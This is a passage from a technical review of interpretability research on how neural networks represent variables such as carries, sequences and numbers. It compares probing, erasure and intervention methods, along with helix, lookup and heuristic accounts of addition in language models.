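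More flexible interventions also failed. One method learned which part of the activation vector to swap between problems with opposite carries. It selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but swapping them produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of test cases for the early checkpoint and 12.5% for the final model. Replacing the activation vectors at eight consecutive tokens produced the predicted answer in none of 64 cases.

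These failures are weaker evidence than the patching results for base digits, where one intervention had a precise effect and two others had none. According to Dalton, the carry might be distributed or nonlinear, but the interventions might also have been in the wrong place or badly optimised, or the model might not use carries as the schoolbook method does. Later positions could also recompute the carry after an intervention at one token, because the two numbers stay in the prompt.

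The model may rely partly on carries that it writes down. Dalton blocked the final model from attending to two written steps, one that worked out a carry and one that used it. This changed the model's answers more often than blocking random pairs of steps did. It also disturbed other digits, so the experiment didn't isolate the value of the carry.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. Their main example was predicting parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from before transformers were widely used. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing the one for each word. They defined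 a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could memorize nearly all the random ones. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorized many of the random tags, so linear probes need a control too.

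A high score on random tags can come partly from the representation, because random tags are easier to learn if the activation vectors identify each word clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that such a score must come from the probe, after a prompt-based probe that seemed the most selective by other tests did well on random tags. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of the representation's effect in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly better accuracy on real tags than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because word identity was easier to read from the first layer.

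A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they used information beyond position. For the base-digit quotients, the untrained network is the more informative control because it shows how much a probe can decode before training.

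A linear probe can be highly selective for a property that the network encodes but does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. On the circle with frequency 56, a parity probe would be perfect on the real labels but would almost always fail to fit random ones, because a line can produce only 12,658 of the roughly 10³⁴ possible labellings of the 113 points. The probe would be highly selective even though parity plays no part in the algorithm.

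### Erasing a direction

Concept erasure tests whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it from the model's activations. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, removes its direction from the activation vectors, and repeats until no linear probe can recover the information. A year later, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which measures how the model's behaviour changes after the information is removed. LEACE, from 2023, replaced the repeated probing with a single formula.

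For one direction v of length one, the removal is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Removing any direction may do some damage, so the experiment needs controls. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed a direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. Accuracy on navigation puzzles written in text fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on Boolean expressions rose by 5.6. Removing any of 101 random directions did not match this effect. In two other models, they could decode spatial information from the pathway for understanding images, but removing directions there did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

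Even with such controls, erasure tests whether a network uses a direction, not whether the researcher's label for that direction is correct. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 using only the circle with frequency 56. Removing the parity direction deletes one of the two coordinates the network needs for addition, and flattens the circle onto a line where every even residue lands within 0.03 of an odd one. The network would probably start making mistakes, which we might wrongly take as evidence that it had been using parity.

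Redundancy can hide a variable that the network uses, as with the six frequencies in Rangamani's recurrent network. A more informative intervention changes a variable to another value and checks whether the network gives the specific answer that the algorithm would produce, as Dalton tried to do with carries.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used cross-layer transcoders to trace which latents in Gemma 2 2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token. They then removed latents rather than the probe's direction. Removing latents that contributed only to the probe reduced its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing latents that contributed only to the next token always changed that token but hardly affected the probe's score.

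This separation results partly from how the latents were chosen. Removing latents that contributed to both the probe's score and the model's next token lowered the score to 36.5 and changed the next token in 38% of cases. A single token is also a narrow test of whether a model uses a concept, and cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a network's steps. Still, the experiment shows that a probe's score can depend heavily on computation that has little effect on the model's immediate output.

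### Sequences stored by magnitude

A probe can also fail to recover a variable that is essential to the algorithm. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them. A GRU updates a single state vector after each symbol, so after the last symbol that vector has to contain the whole sequence.

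The smallest networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence and distinguished the positions by magnitude. A much simplified version needs only one number. Let the symbol a count as +1 and b as −1, and multiply the three positions by 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence a, b, b is then stored as

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44

The first symbol has the largest effect, so the positive sign means that it is a. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second symbol is b. Adding back 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also b. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. The GRU can remove each symbol's contribution because it receives its last output as its next input.

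A linear probe on this single number is a threshold. Over all eight possible sequences, the best threshold for each symbol is right 100% of the time for the first, 75% for the second and 62.5% for the third. The number determines all three symbols, but reading the later ones requires first removing the effect of the earlier ones.

The table compares trained GRUs with state vectors of different widths. The linear probe had to decode the sequence from the final state. In the last two columns, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace stored symbols, first by swapping a separate linear subspace for each position, then by adding the difference between two symbols at the right magnitude.

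| Width | Sequences repeated correctly | Linear probe | Swap by subspace | Swap by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 1% | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 1% | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 31% | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 89% | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 97% | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 94% |

At width 64, the linear probe's result suggests that the state barely contains the sequence, yet the network repeats the sequence from that state. An ordinary nonlinear probe did only slightly better, at 4%. A probe designed to extract one symbol at a time reached 97%, but designing it required first guessing the form of the code.

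At width 256, the probe reads individual symbols well, but swapping single positions usually fails. Swapping the subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked 97% of the time, so these networks seem to store pairs rather than individual symbols.

The magnitude swap also works on the widest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think this is because all the networks close their gates in sequence as they read, and a gradual change of scale can imitate this. A successful intervention can therefore be consistent with more than one description of how a network encodes its input.

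This kind of code suits a sequence that the network reads back in order, and it depends on the network receiving its own outputs. When the GRUs didn't receive theirs, a linear probe reached 89% at width 64. Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could appear in transformers, but didn't test any.

### Does the architecture force linear readability?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that linear methods succeed on transformers because the architecture makes much of their internal communication linear. An attention head applies a fixed matrix to the information it moves between positions, and the final layer computes each possible next token's logit as a dot product.

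Their main theorem concerns features that such a linear step can read. Suppose some combination of the logits depends only on which country a text is about. That combination is the dot product w·h of a fixed direction w and the activation vector h, so two texts about the same country must give the same value of w·h, however much their activations differ in perpendicular directions. Information about the country is therefore available along w in every context.

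The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. The theorem covers only features that are already linearly decodable, and it doesn't show that every variable a network uses is linearly decodable. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in nonlinear steps, such as choosing which positions to attend to, may be exceptions.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear final layer. In one run, the network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activation vectors reached only about 20%. The probe succeeded in runs where the representations of the numbers formed circles. They conclude that a linear final layer would have required linearly readable structure. But an ordinary transformer also has MLPs between its attention sublayers, and these can use information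 that no linear probe can read.

The circle of 113 residues is also a counterexample to a step in their appendix. To bound the number of dimensions a feature needs, they claim that K classes can be linearly separable only if the classes' average vectors are affinely independent, which takes K − 1 dimensions. For 113 residues that would be 112 dimensions, but the circle needs only two. Their bound of at most K − 1 dimensions still holds, but a network can use far fewer.

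There is better evidence that many everyday concepts are linearly readable. In Llama 3 8B, activation vectors for country names were used as directions to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", without training a probe. The best attention head correctly classified 83% of descriptions of five countries, but only 52% of sentences expressing six emotions. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many heads.

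The GRUs don't contradict the theorem, because their output layer is also linear and needs only the next symbol to be linearly readable. Later symbols can stay in a form that a linear probe can't read until their turn comes. The architectural argument therefore supports only the least demanding standard of recovery, that a variable can be decoded, and only for variables that a linear step can read at that point. It doesn't guarantee a short description, since it applies equally to 113 separate detectors for one circle. It also doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness, since the quotients in the base-digit network were linearly readable at a token from which the output took only D.

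## Addition in language models: lookup features, number helices and heuristics

Large language models can add two-digit numbers in a single step, without writing out any working. Three groups have tried to explain how. One studied the latents of a transcoder and described a lookup table, another studied circles in activation space and described a rotation, and the third studied single neurons and described a collection of rough rules. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 illustrates how much these explanations have in common, although they sound incompatible.

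### Final digits and approximate size

Ameisen and colleagues traced this sum in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder in place of the model's MLPs. They plotted each latent's value on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these plots, a latent that responds to the total makes diagonal stripes, and one that responds to final digits makes a regular grid.

According to their graph, the model works out the final digit and the approximate size in parallel. On one path, latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. On the other paths, latents for the rough size of each number lead to a latent for sums near 92. Together, these results point to 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

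The latents for pairs act like entries in a printed addition table, and some step of this kind is unavoidable. Before its threshold, a latent at the "=" sign adds up what it reads about each number:

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). Suppose a latent is active exactly when f is positive. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the latent must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A latent can therefore detect one pair of digits in a single step, but not a total.

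To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of latents and observed the effects on the rest of the model. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the whole final-digit path, left the size path mostly intact, and made the model answer 98, as would happen if it kept the nineties and added 9 to 9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, so they caution against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the latent for the pair spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

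These experiments support the separation into two kinds of path, but they don't measure how much of the model's addition the graph explains. The transcoder is also a fairly rough substitute for the MLPs, since even its largest version for this model has a reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder can also match a layer's output through different steps from the ones the layer uses, so the table might exist only in the transcoder.

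### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by examining how models represent numbers. They studied three open models on the same 10,000 sums. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

GPT-J's activation vectors for the numbers vary in regular cycles, with strong components at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also contain a trend that is roughly a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because we count in tens, and modelled each number n as a combination of nine functions:

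n, and cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This combination of circles and a line is called a generalized helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle, as small networks do when they add modulo a prime.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total angle | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
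| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95, or close to it |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the last circle, and the circles with shorter periods help to separate them, as extra frequencies do in modular addition.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a sum such as a′ + b, replaced the representation of a′ with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much this raised the logit of a + b. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase from using the complete activation vector of a. Using only the nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

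Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert it to logits. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as a combination of linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. Substituting these formulas for the real inputs preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance.

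Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities for sums of angles to combine the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum, but they could not isolate that calculation. Their evidence for rotation is that the model represents the two numbers and their sum at the correct angles. A lookup table from digit pairs to their sums would produce the same evidence.

### Neurons that each apply a partial rule

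In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, using some of the same models. They studied all four arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They located the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic, then plotted when the most important neurons are active.

Many neurons follow a rule that is easy to state. One in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of only one of the two numbers, such as being even, and pass that information to later layers. Each neuron adds a little support for the right answer and for many wrong ones.

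In a simplified example, three neurons respond to 36 + 59. One promotes odd answers, another promotes multiples of 5, and the third promotes answers from 90 to 99. 95 is the only answer that all three promote. Real neurons overlap much more and follow such rules less exactly.

Nikankin and colleagues identified parts of Llama 3 8B that preserved 96% of the correct answer's logit, by their normalized measure, when they fixed everything else at its average value. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough for high performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. Removing all the neurons for a rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because several other rules usually support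 the same answer.

The three sets of results are hard to rank because they measure different things.

| Study | Models | Unit | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | transcoder latents | effects of interventions on one sum, with no overall share |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J in detail, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | circles and a line | 86% of the effect of a number's full activation vector; about 75% of the important neurons' performance |
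| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B in detail, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | neurons | rules for 91% of the important neurons, within components that preserve 96% of the answer's logit |

### How lookup latents could tile a helix

A latent that reads two circles can behave exactly like an entry in an addition table. Suppose its input is

cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10)

This equals 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. If either digit is different, it is at most 1.81. With a threshold of 1.9, the latent is active only on that pair of final digits, and 100 such latents would cover every pair. Each latent could then write the correct point on the answer's circle, such as 180° for an answer ending in 5.

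The same method produces latents for approximate size. With a period of 100 instead of 10, a latent centred on 36 and 59 with a threshold of 1.9 is active when both numbers are within 5 of those values, or when one is exact and the other is within 7. The precise and rough latents in Claude could therefore be the same kind of tile on circles of different periods. They would tile the whole torus formed by the two numbers' circles. They couldn't tile only the answer's circle in one step, because no latent can detect a total.

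Ameisen and colleagues noticed the resemblance and describe their latents as showing high- and low-precision versions of the helix method. But they note that some important latents respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and that waves don't describe these latents well.

Testing the idea would require a helix and a transcoder from the same model. If the idea is right, the directions that the lookup latents read should lie mostly within the helix and follow the order of the digits. Removing the helix from the activation vector should switch these latents off, and removing everything else should leave them working. The most informative test would move a number's point slowly around its circle, through positions between the digits. Neighbouring latents should then activate in order. If the model rotates the helix, the point representing the answer should also move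 steadily, but if it uses a lookup table, that point should stay nearly still and then jump. None of these studies ran such tests on addition, and the tracing and helix studies used different models.

### A counting task where the latents do tile a curve

Researchers have made most of this comparison for another kind of number. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although its input is a list of tokens of varying length.

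Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that each cover a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Each latent covers part of this curve, and reconstructions from the ten latents alone follow it closely, with slight kinks at the latents' directions. When they replaced the count in those six dimensions with a different one, the model changed its decision about the line break, which shows that the model uses the curve to make that decision.

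A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Someone who relied on the probe could have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

The curve also lets an attention head detect the end of a line by comparing the current count with the line's width, without a lookup table. The head transforms the two curves so that the vector for a count of 45, for example, points the same way as the vector for a width slightly above 45. The dot product is then largest when the line is almost full, whatever the width. Latents that only add can't make this comparison, but attention multiplies two vectors, so a single head can respond to the difference between two numbers. Several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the space left.

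The curve is the sum of contributions from five heads in the first layer, each close to a straight line. This sum predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers. Describing this computation as a list of latents splits it into many small pieces and connections, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports SAE latents with similar hill-shaped responses to position in open models, and finds that automatically written labels often don't describe the latents' role in counting.

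This result comes from the same model, so it makes tiling a more plausible explanation of the addition latents. The evidence is indirect, because the model could still store sums of final digits as a table.

### Neurons that work on circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connects the neurons to the helix more directly in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Although it represents months on a circle, it doesn't find the answer by moving six places around that circle.

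To show this, they took the part of the activation vector that holds the result in a question about months and copied it into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. At the layer where the addition happens, they could not find the month circle at the position that produces the answer. It appeared there several layers later. The circle does represent the month, but the model doesn't use it to do the addition.

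Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing the rest of that MLP left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

The neurons fall into groups whose activity has a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. As in the pizza network, the right answer comes from the total of a group's outputs. For 36 + 59, the period-5 group should point to 0 and the period-10 group to 5. Two neurons track whether the answer is odd or even, and removing them shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

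Those two neurons fit both accounts. Nikankin and colleagues would say they follow rules about odd and even numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would call their output the period-2 part of the helix.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from May 2026, describes the same neurons as a calculator that solves several small addition problems in parallel. In one demonstration, changing the position on all the circles at once changes the month the model gives to match. But this required making the circles many times larger than they naturally are, so Goodfire calls its account incomplete. Removing the 28 neurons gives better evidence that the model normally depends on them.

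Researchers only partly understand how the neurons add the angles. In Llama, each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the activation vector. On questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a reading of one number by a reading of the other, which is the kind of multiplication the trigonometric identities need. On ordinary sums, both readings mix the two numbers. GPT-J's neurons have no such multiplication built in, so the two models may produce similar helices by different steps.

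### Which variable does a curve belong to?

A curve can appear to represent one variable but actually represent another. The final digit of a sum is determined by the final digits of the two numbers, so a probe for the sum's final digit may be reading those of the two numbers instead. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, at the "=" sign in the same three models as the helix study, for both addition and multiplication.

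The researchers asked four questions about each variable: whether a probe can decode it, what shape it forms, whether that shape survives the removal of related variables, and whether changing the shape affects the answer. Each case was one variable at one layer of one model, on one task and with one way of preparing the activation vectors. Without special preparation, a probe could decode the variable in 89% of cases. Of the 1,330 cases tested for whether the shape survived the removal of related variables, only 19% passed, and 46 met all four criteria.

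In the third test, Kumar and colleagues call a shape "owned" only if the evidence for it, compared with a smooth curve, becomes stronger after they remove the related variables. Otherwise they call it "inherited". A final digit that the model calculates from other variables would usually count as inherited, even if the model later uses it. Changing the shape affected the answer in 41% of cases for owned shapes and 42% for inherited ones. Most of the curves may therefore be useful despite the low total, but that total does mean that finding a circle for the answer's final digit is poor evidence that the model holds that digit as a separate variable.

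In every comparison with a clear winner, the best shape was a torus or a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number). This refines the helix account more than it contradicts it, because the helix in these comparisons had only one period instead of four.

The shapes explained more of GPT-J's behaviour than of Llama's. For addition in GPT-J, removing the directions that a shape occupies lowered accuracy by 15.0 points on average, while removing all the directions that the probe used lowered it by 21.5. In Llama, the drops were 2.0 and 6.3 points. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found the helix less important in Llama than in the other two models.

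### How far the accounts conflict

For ordinary addition, the helix and the partial rules seem to be largely the same computation described in different ways. Rules about odd numbers, final digits and ranges describe where a wave is high. Nikankin and colleagues matched a neuron to a rule if the problems that activate the neuron most and those that the rule covers overlapped by just over 60%. A neuron that follows a period-10 wave in the answer could easily be matched to a rule for answers ending in 5, so the 91% match isn't evidence against a helix.

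Their removal experiments don't distinguish between the accounts either, because removing a neuron that follows a wave would also do the most damage on problems where the wave is high. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' mistakes with the reliability of a true algorithm, but the mistakes fit both accounts, since a model that adds slightly inaccurate angles will sometimes get the wrong number. When Llama 3 8B made mistakes, it still had enough neurons with relevant rules, but together they gave the right answer less support than when it answered correctly.

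Disagreement remains about whether a short formula can describe what the neurons do. In the small networks that add modulo a prime, a neuron's frequency and angle predict both when it is active and what it outputs. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues found that the periods match and showed, on the sums they used as examples, that the outputs point to the right answer. These findings provide a substantial part of such a formula, but Feucht and colleagues don't derive each neuron's output angle from its input angles, so one still has to list what each neuron does.

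The accounts also differ on the middle step, which Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as a rotation and Ameisen and colleagues as a lookup. Both could be right about the models they studied. A lookup table for final digits needs only 100 entries, one for each pair, and people who learned addition at school use the same kind of table.

### Where a long list may be correct

The case for a list of separate rules is stronger outside addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried their helix on five other tasks. It did no better than a polynomial on dividing by 5 and rounding down. On multiplying by 1.5, the helix had 66% of the effect of the full activation vector, compared with 85% for the nine directions of greatest variation. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation. Some of these neurons may have a shorter description that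 nobody has found, but a set of separate rules is a reasonable working account of multiplication and division.

The latents for numbers that begin with 9 or 95 are another candidate. Leading digits matter in dates, prices and many other kinds of text, so a model could well learn them separately from any procedure for adding.

Llama may also use a memorized list to convert a sum to a month. It could turn 14 into February either by subtracting 12 or by using a memorized pairing. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse this step, but the model's mistakes suggest memorization. For example, it gives the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October. When the researchers copied its internal result for questions like this into an addition prompt, the model produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. A rule that subtracts 12 until the result is 12 or less would turn 30 into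 June as reliably as it turns 14 into February, whereas a list learned from ordinary text might have no entry for 30.

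## Units larger than one direction, and comparing explanations by length

If Llama converts sums to months with a memorized table, a long list of entries is the right explanation. A dictionary that tiles a circle also produces a long list. The length of such a list is a fault only if a shorter description would predict the network's behaviour just as accurately, including under interventions.

### What a list of latents leaves out

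In an Apollo Research essay, Jake Mendel objects that a list of latents leaves out the positions of their directions, such as the order of the days of the week around a circle. He thinks the objection would hold even if SAEs achieved everything their developers could hope for, including perfect reconstruction and descriptions that predict exactly when each latent is active.

Besides the circles, he cites two-dimensional maps of SAE directions as evidence that a latent's position reflects its meaning. Related latents appear close together in these maps, whereas arbitrary positions would produce a random scatter. He also cites larger SAEs, which often replace a broad latent with several narrower ones.

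Mendel then asks what an SAE would find in a space where the distance between two sentences always matches their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. An SAE could find both clusters and give them sensible labels. But the clusters would result from how the space is arranged, and the network might not use them as variables.

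One of the researchers who found the circles for days and months replied that such shapes may be uncommon. Of about 2,000 groups of latents from Mistral 7B, only those for days and months were clearly interesting, although the search could have missed other shapes.

Another reply is to add the similarity between every pair of latents to the list. This would determine all the positions, up to a rotation of the whole space. But one commenter objected that this concedes the argument, since the similarities are nearly equivalent to the directions themselves. An SAE with 33,000 latents on a 4,096-dimensional layer would have about 540 million similarities, four times as many numbers as its decoder matrix.

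*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a stronger defence of the list. Suppose that M directions describe every activation vector exactly, using at most K at a time, and that the inputs include a rich enough variety of every combination of K features. The paper proves that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the vectors using fewer than K directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K. In a network that meets these conditions, a long list would be the most economical dictionary.

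The theory predicts that larger SAEs will keep the latents of smaller ones and add rarer latents. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This is good evidence that many latents are not arbitrary pieces of something larger.

However, the theorem can't apply to a circle centred on the origin, because it requires that no mixture of 2K or fewer directions cancels to zero. Every point on such a circle has an opposite point, and each of the two can be written with at most K directions. Adding the two descriptions gives a mixture of at most 2K directions that does cancel. The theorem also compares dictionaries only with other dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether a formula would be shorter than all of them.

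### Counting the numbers in an explanation

We can compare a dictionary with a formula by counting all the information a reader would need to rebuild the activation vectors from each. This follows a principle from statistics called minimum description length. The total is the length of the general description plus the length of the extra message for each input.

Consider a variable on a circle of radius 1, in a model with 4,096-dimensional activation vectors. The formula is

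x = u cos θ + v sin θ

where u and v are two perpendicular directions. Suppose all angles are equally likely and we accept a squared error of 0.1%. Tiling with one active latent then takes about 57 latents. With the formula, rounding θ to one of 57 equally spaced angles gives the same accuracy.

| Description | Numbers to store | Bits for each input |
|---|---|---|
| 57 separate tiles | 233,472 | 5.8 |
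| Axis code with four latents | 16,384 | 9.4 |
| Formula with u and v | 8,192 | 5.8 |

The tiles and the formula need equally long messages because each message picks one of 57 angles, but the tiles need 28.5 times as many numbers to store their directions. We could remove this difference by adding a rule that the 57 directions are equally spaced in the plane of u and v. But that rule would give the reader the formula, so the list of tiles would add nothing.

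The axis code needs a longer message because it doesn't use the fact that the points lie on a circle. It has to specify which two latents are active and a separate value for each, rounded to about 13 levels. Many of the combinations of values it can encode are inside or outside the circle and never occur.

The smaller dictionary doesn't always give the shorter description. At 16 bits per stored number, the tiles take about 3.5 million more bits to store than the axis code, but they save about 3.5 bits on each input that contains the variable. After about a million such inputs, tiling is shorter than the axis code, though the formula is still shorter than both. SAEs often train on hundreds of millions of tokens, so a common variable could easily appear that often.

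The gap widens when we count the rules that connect variables. A lookup table for adding two of these angles needs 3,249 entries, one for every pair of tiles. Halving the typical error doubles the number of tiles and quadruples the size of the table. The formula needs only the two trigonometric identities for sums of angles, whatever the accuracy.

For other variables, a list of directions is the best description. If a model represented the seven days of the week along seven unrelated directions, no formula could replace the list, and seven latents would be the right description. The comparison also depends on what the reader already knows, because the formula is short only for someone who knows what a cosine is.

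A short explanation can be wrong about how a network works. For example, the one-sentence rule of Othello would be the wrong explanation for a network that has a separate detector for each pattern of discs. We should therefore compare lengths only among explanations that describe the network's steps correctly.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to prove something about its performance. Researchers can judge the explanation by how much computation the proof takes and how close the proven result comes to the network's real performance. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Jason Gross and colleagues developed the compact proof approach in 2024 using small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers.

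Yip and colleagues apply the same standard to modular addition. They object that the earlier account of the pizza network relied on running its MLP on every input. This produced a complete table of the MLP's inputs and outputs, which compressed nothing and isn't feasible to make when there are many more inputs.

Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 pairs of numbers, and running them all through 512 neurons takes about 1.8 million neuron evaluations. The number of pairs grows as the square of the modulus. By treating the neurons as rectangles under a curve, Yip and colleagues could aim for a bound that requires an amount of computation that depends on the number of weights in the MLP, not on the number of pairs. This loses some accuracy because the rectangles only approximate the area under the curve.

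In a simplified network, such a bound can prove the answers to every pair correct at once. Suppose the network adds up cosine scores at the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, so that the right answer should score 4 and every other candidate at most 1.9. Suppose we can also prove from the weights that the score at each frequency is never off by more than 0.26. The right answer then scores at least 2.96 and every other candidate at most 2.94, which proves that the network gets all 3,481 sums right without our running any of them. The proof for a real pizza network needs a further step, because the network's scores shrink when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other.

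If we could prove only that each score is off by at most 0.3, the argument would fail, because the right answer might score as little as 2.8 and a wrong one as much as 3.1. The network might still never make a mistake, but the proof has to allow for errors that lower the right answer's score and raise a wrong one's at the same time. That makes compact proofs hard to extend to large networks, where small unexplained errors add up over many layers. Their advantage over a transcoder's reconstruction score is that they are about the original weights, so a replacement that uses different steps can't be mistaken for the original network.

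### Latents that cover several dimensions

The formula for a circle is short because it uses a plane as its unit. An SAE can split such a plane across several latents, and grouping them afterwards, for example with an Ising model, can sometimes recover it. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, tried to avoid this splitting by training a dictionary whose units can be combined into larger ones.

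Each latent in a bilinear autoencoder multiplies two readings of the activation vector:

z = (l·x)(r·x)

The autoencoder doesn't reconstruct x itself. It reconstructs a table of the products of every pair of entries in x. Combining latents can then describe shapes that a single direction can't. For example,

(u·x)² + (v·x)²

is the squared distance from the origin in the plane of u and v, so it has the same value all the way round a circle. Adding two ordinary projections only gives a projection along a third direction.

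To encourage each latent to be active on few inputs, Dooms and Gauderis penalize its density:

density = (‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

Here z lists the latent's values on n inputs. The density is 0 if the latent is active on only one input, and 1 if its values are equally large on all of them. Doubling every value leaves the density unchanged, so this penalty doesn't shrink the values as the usual SAE penalty does.

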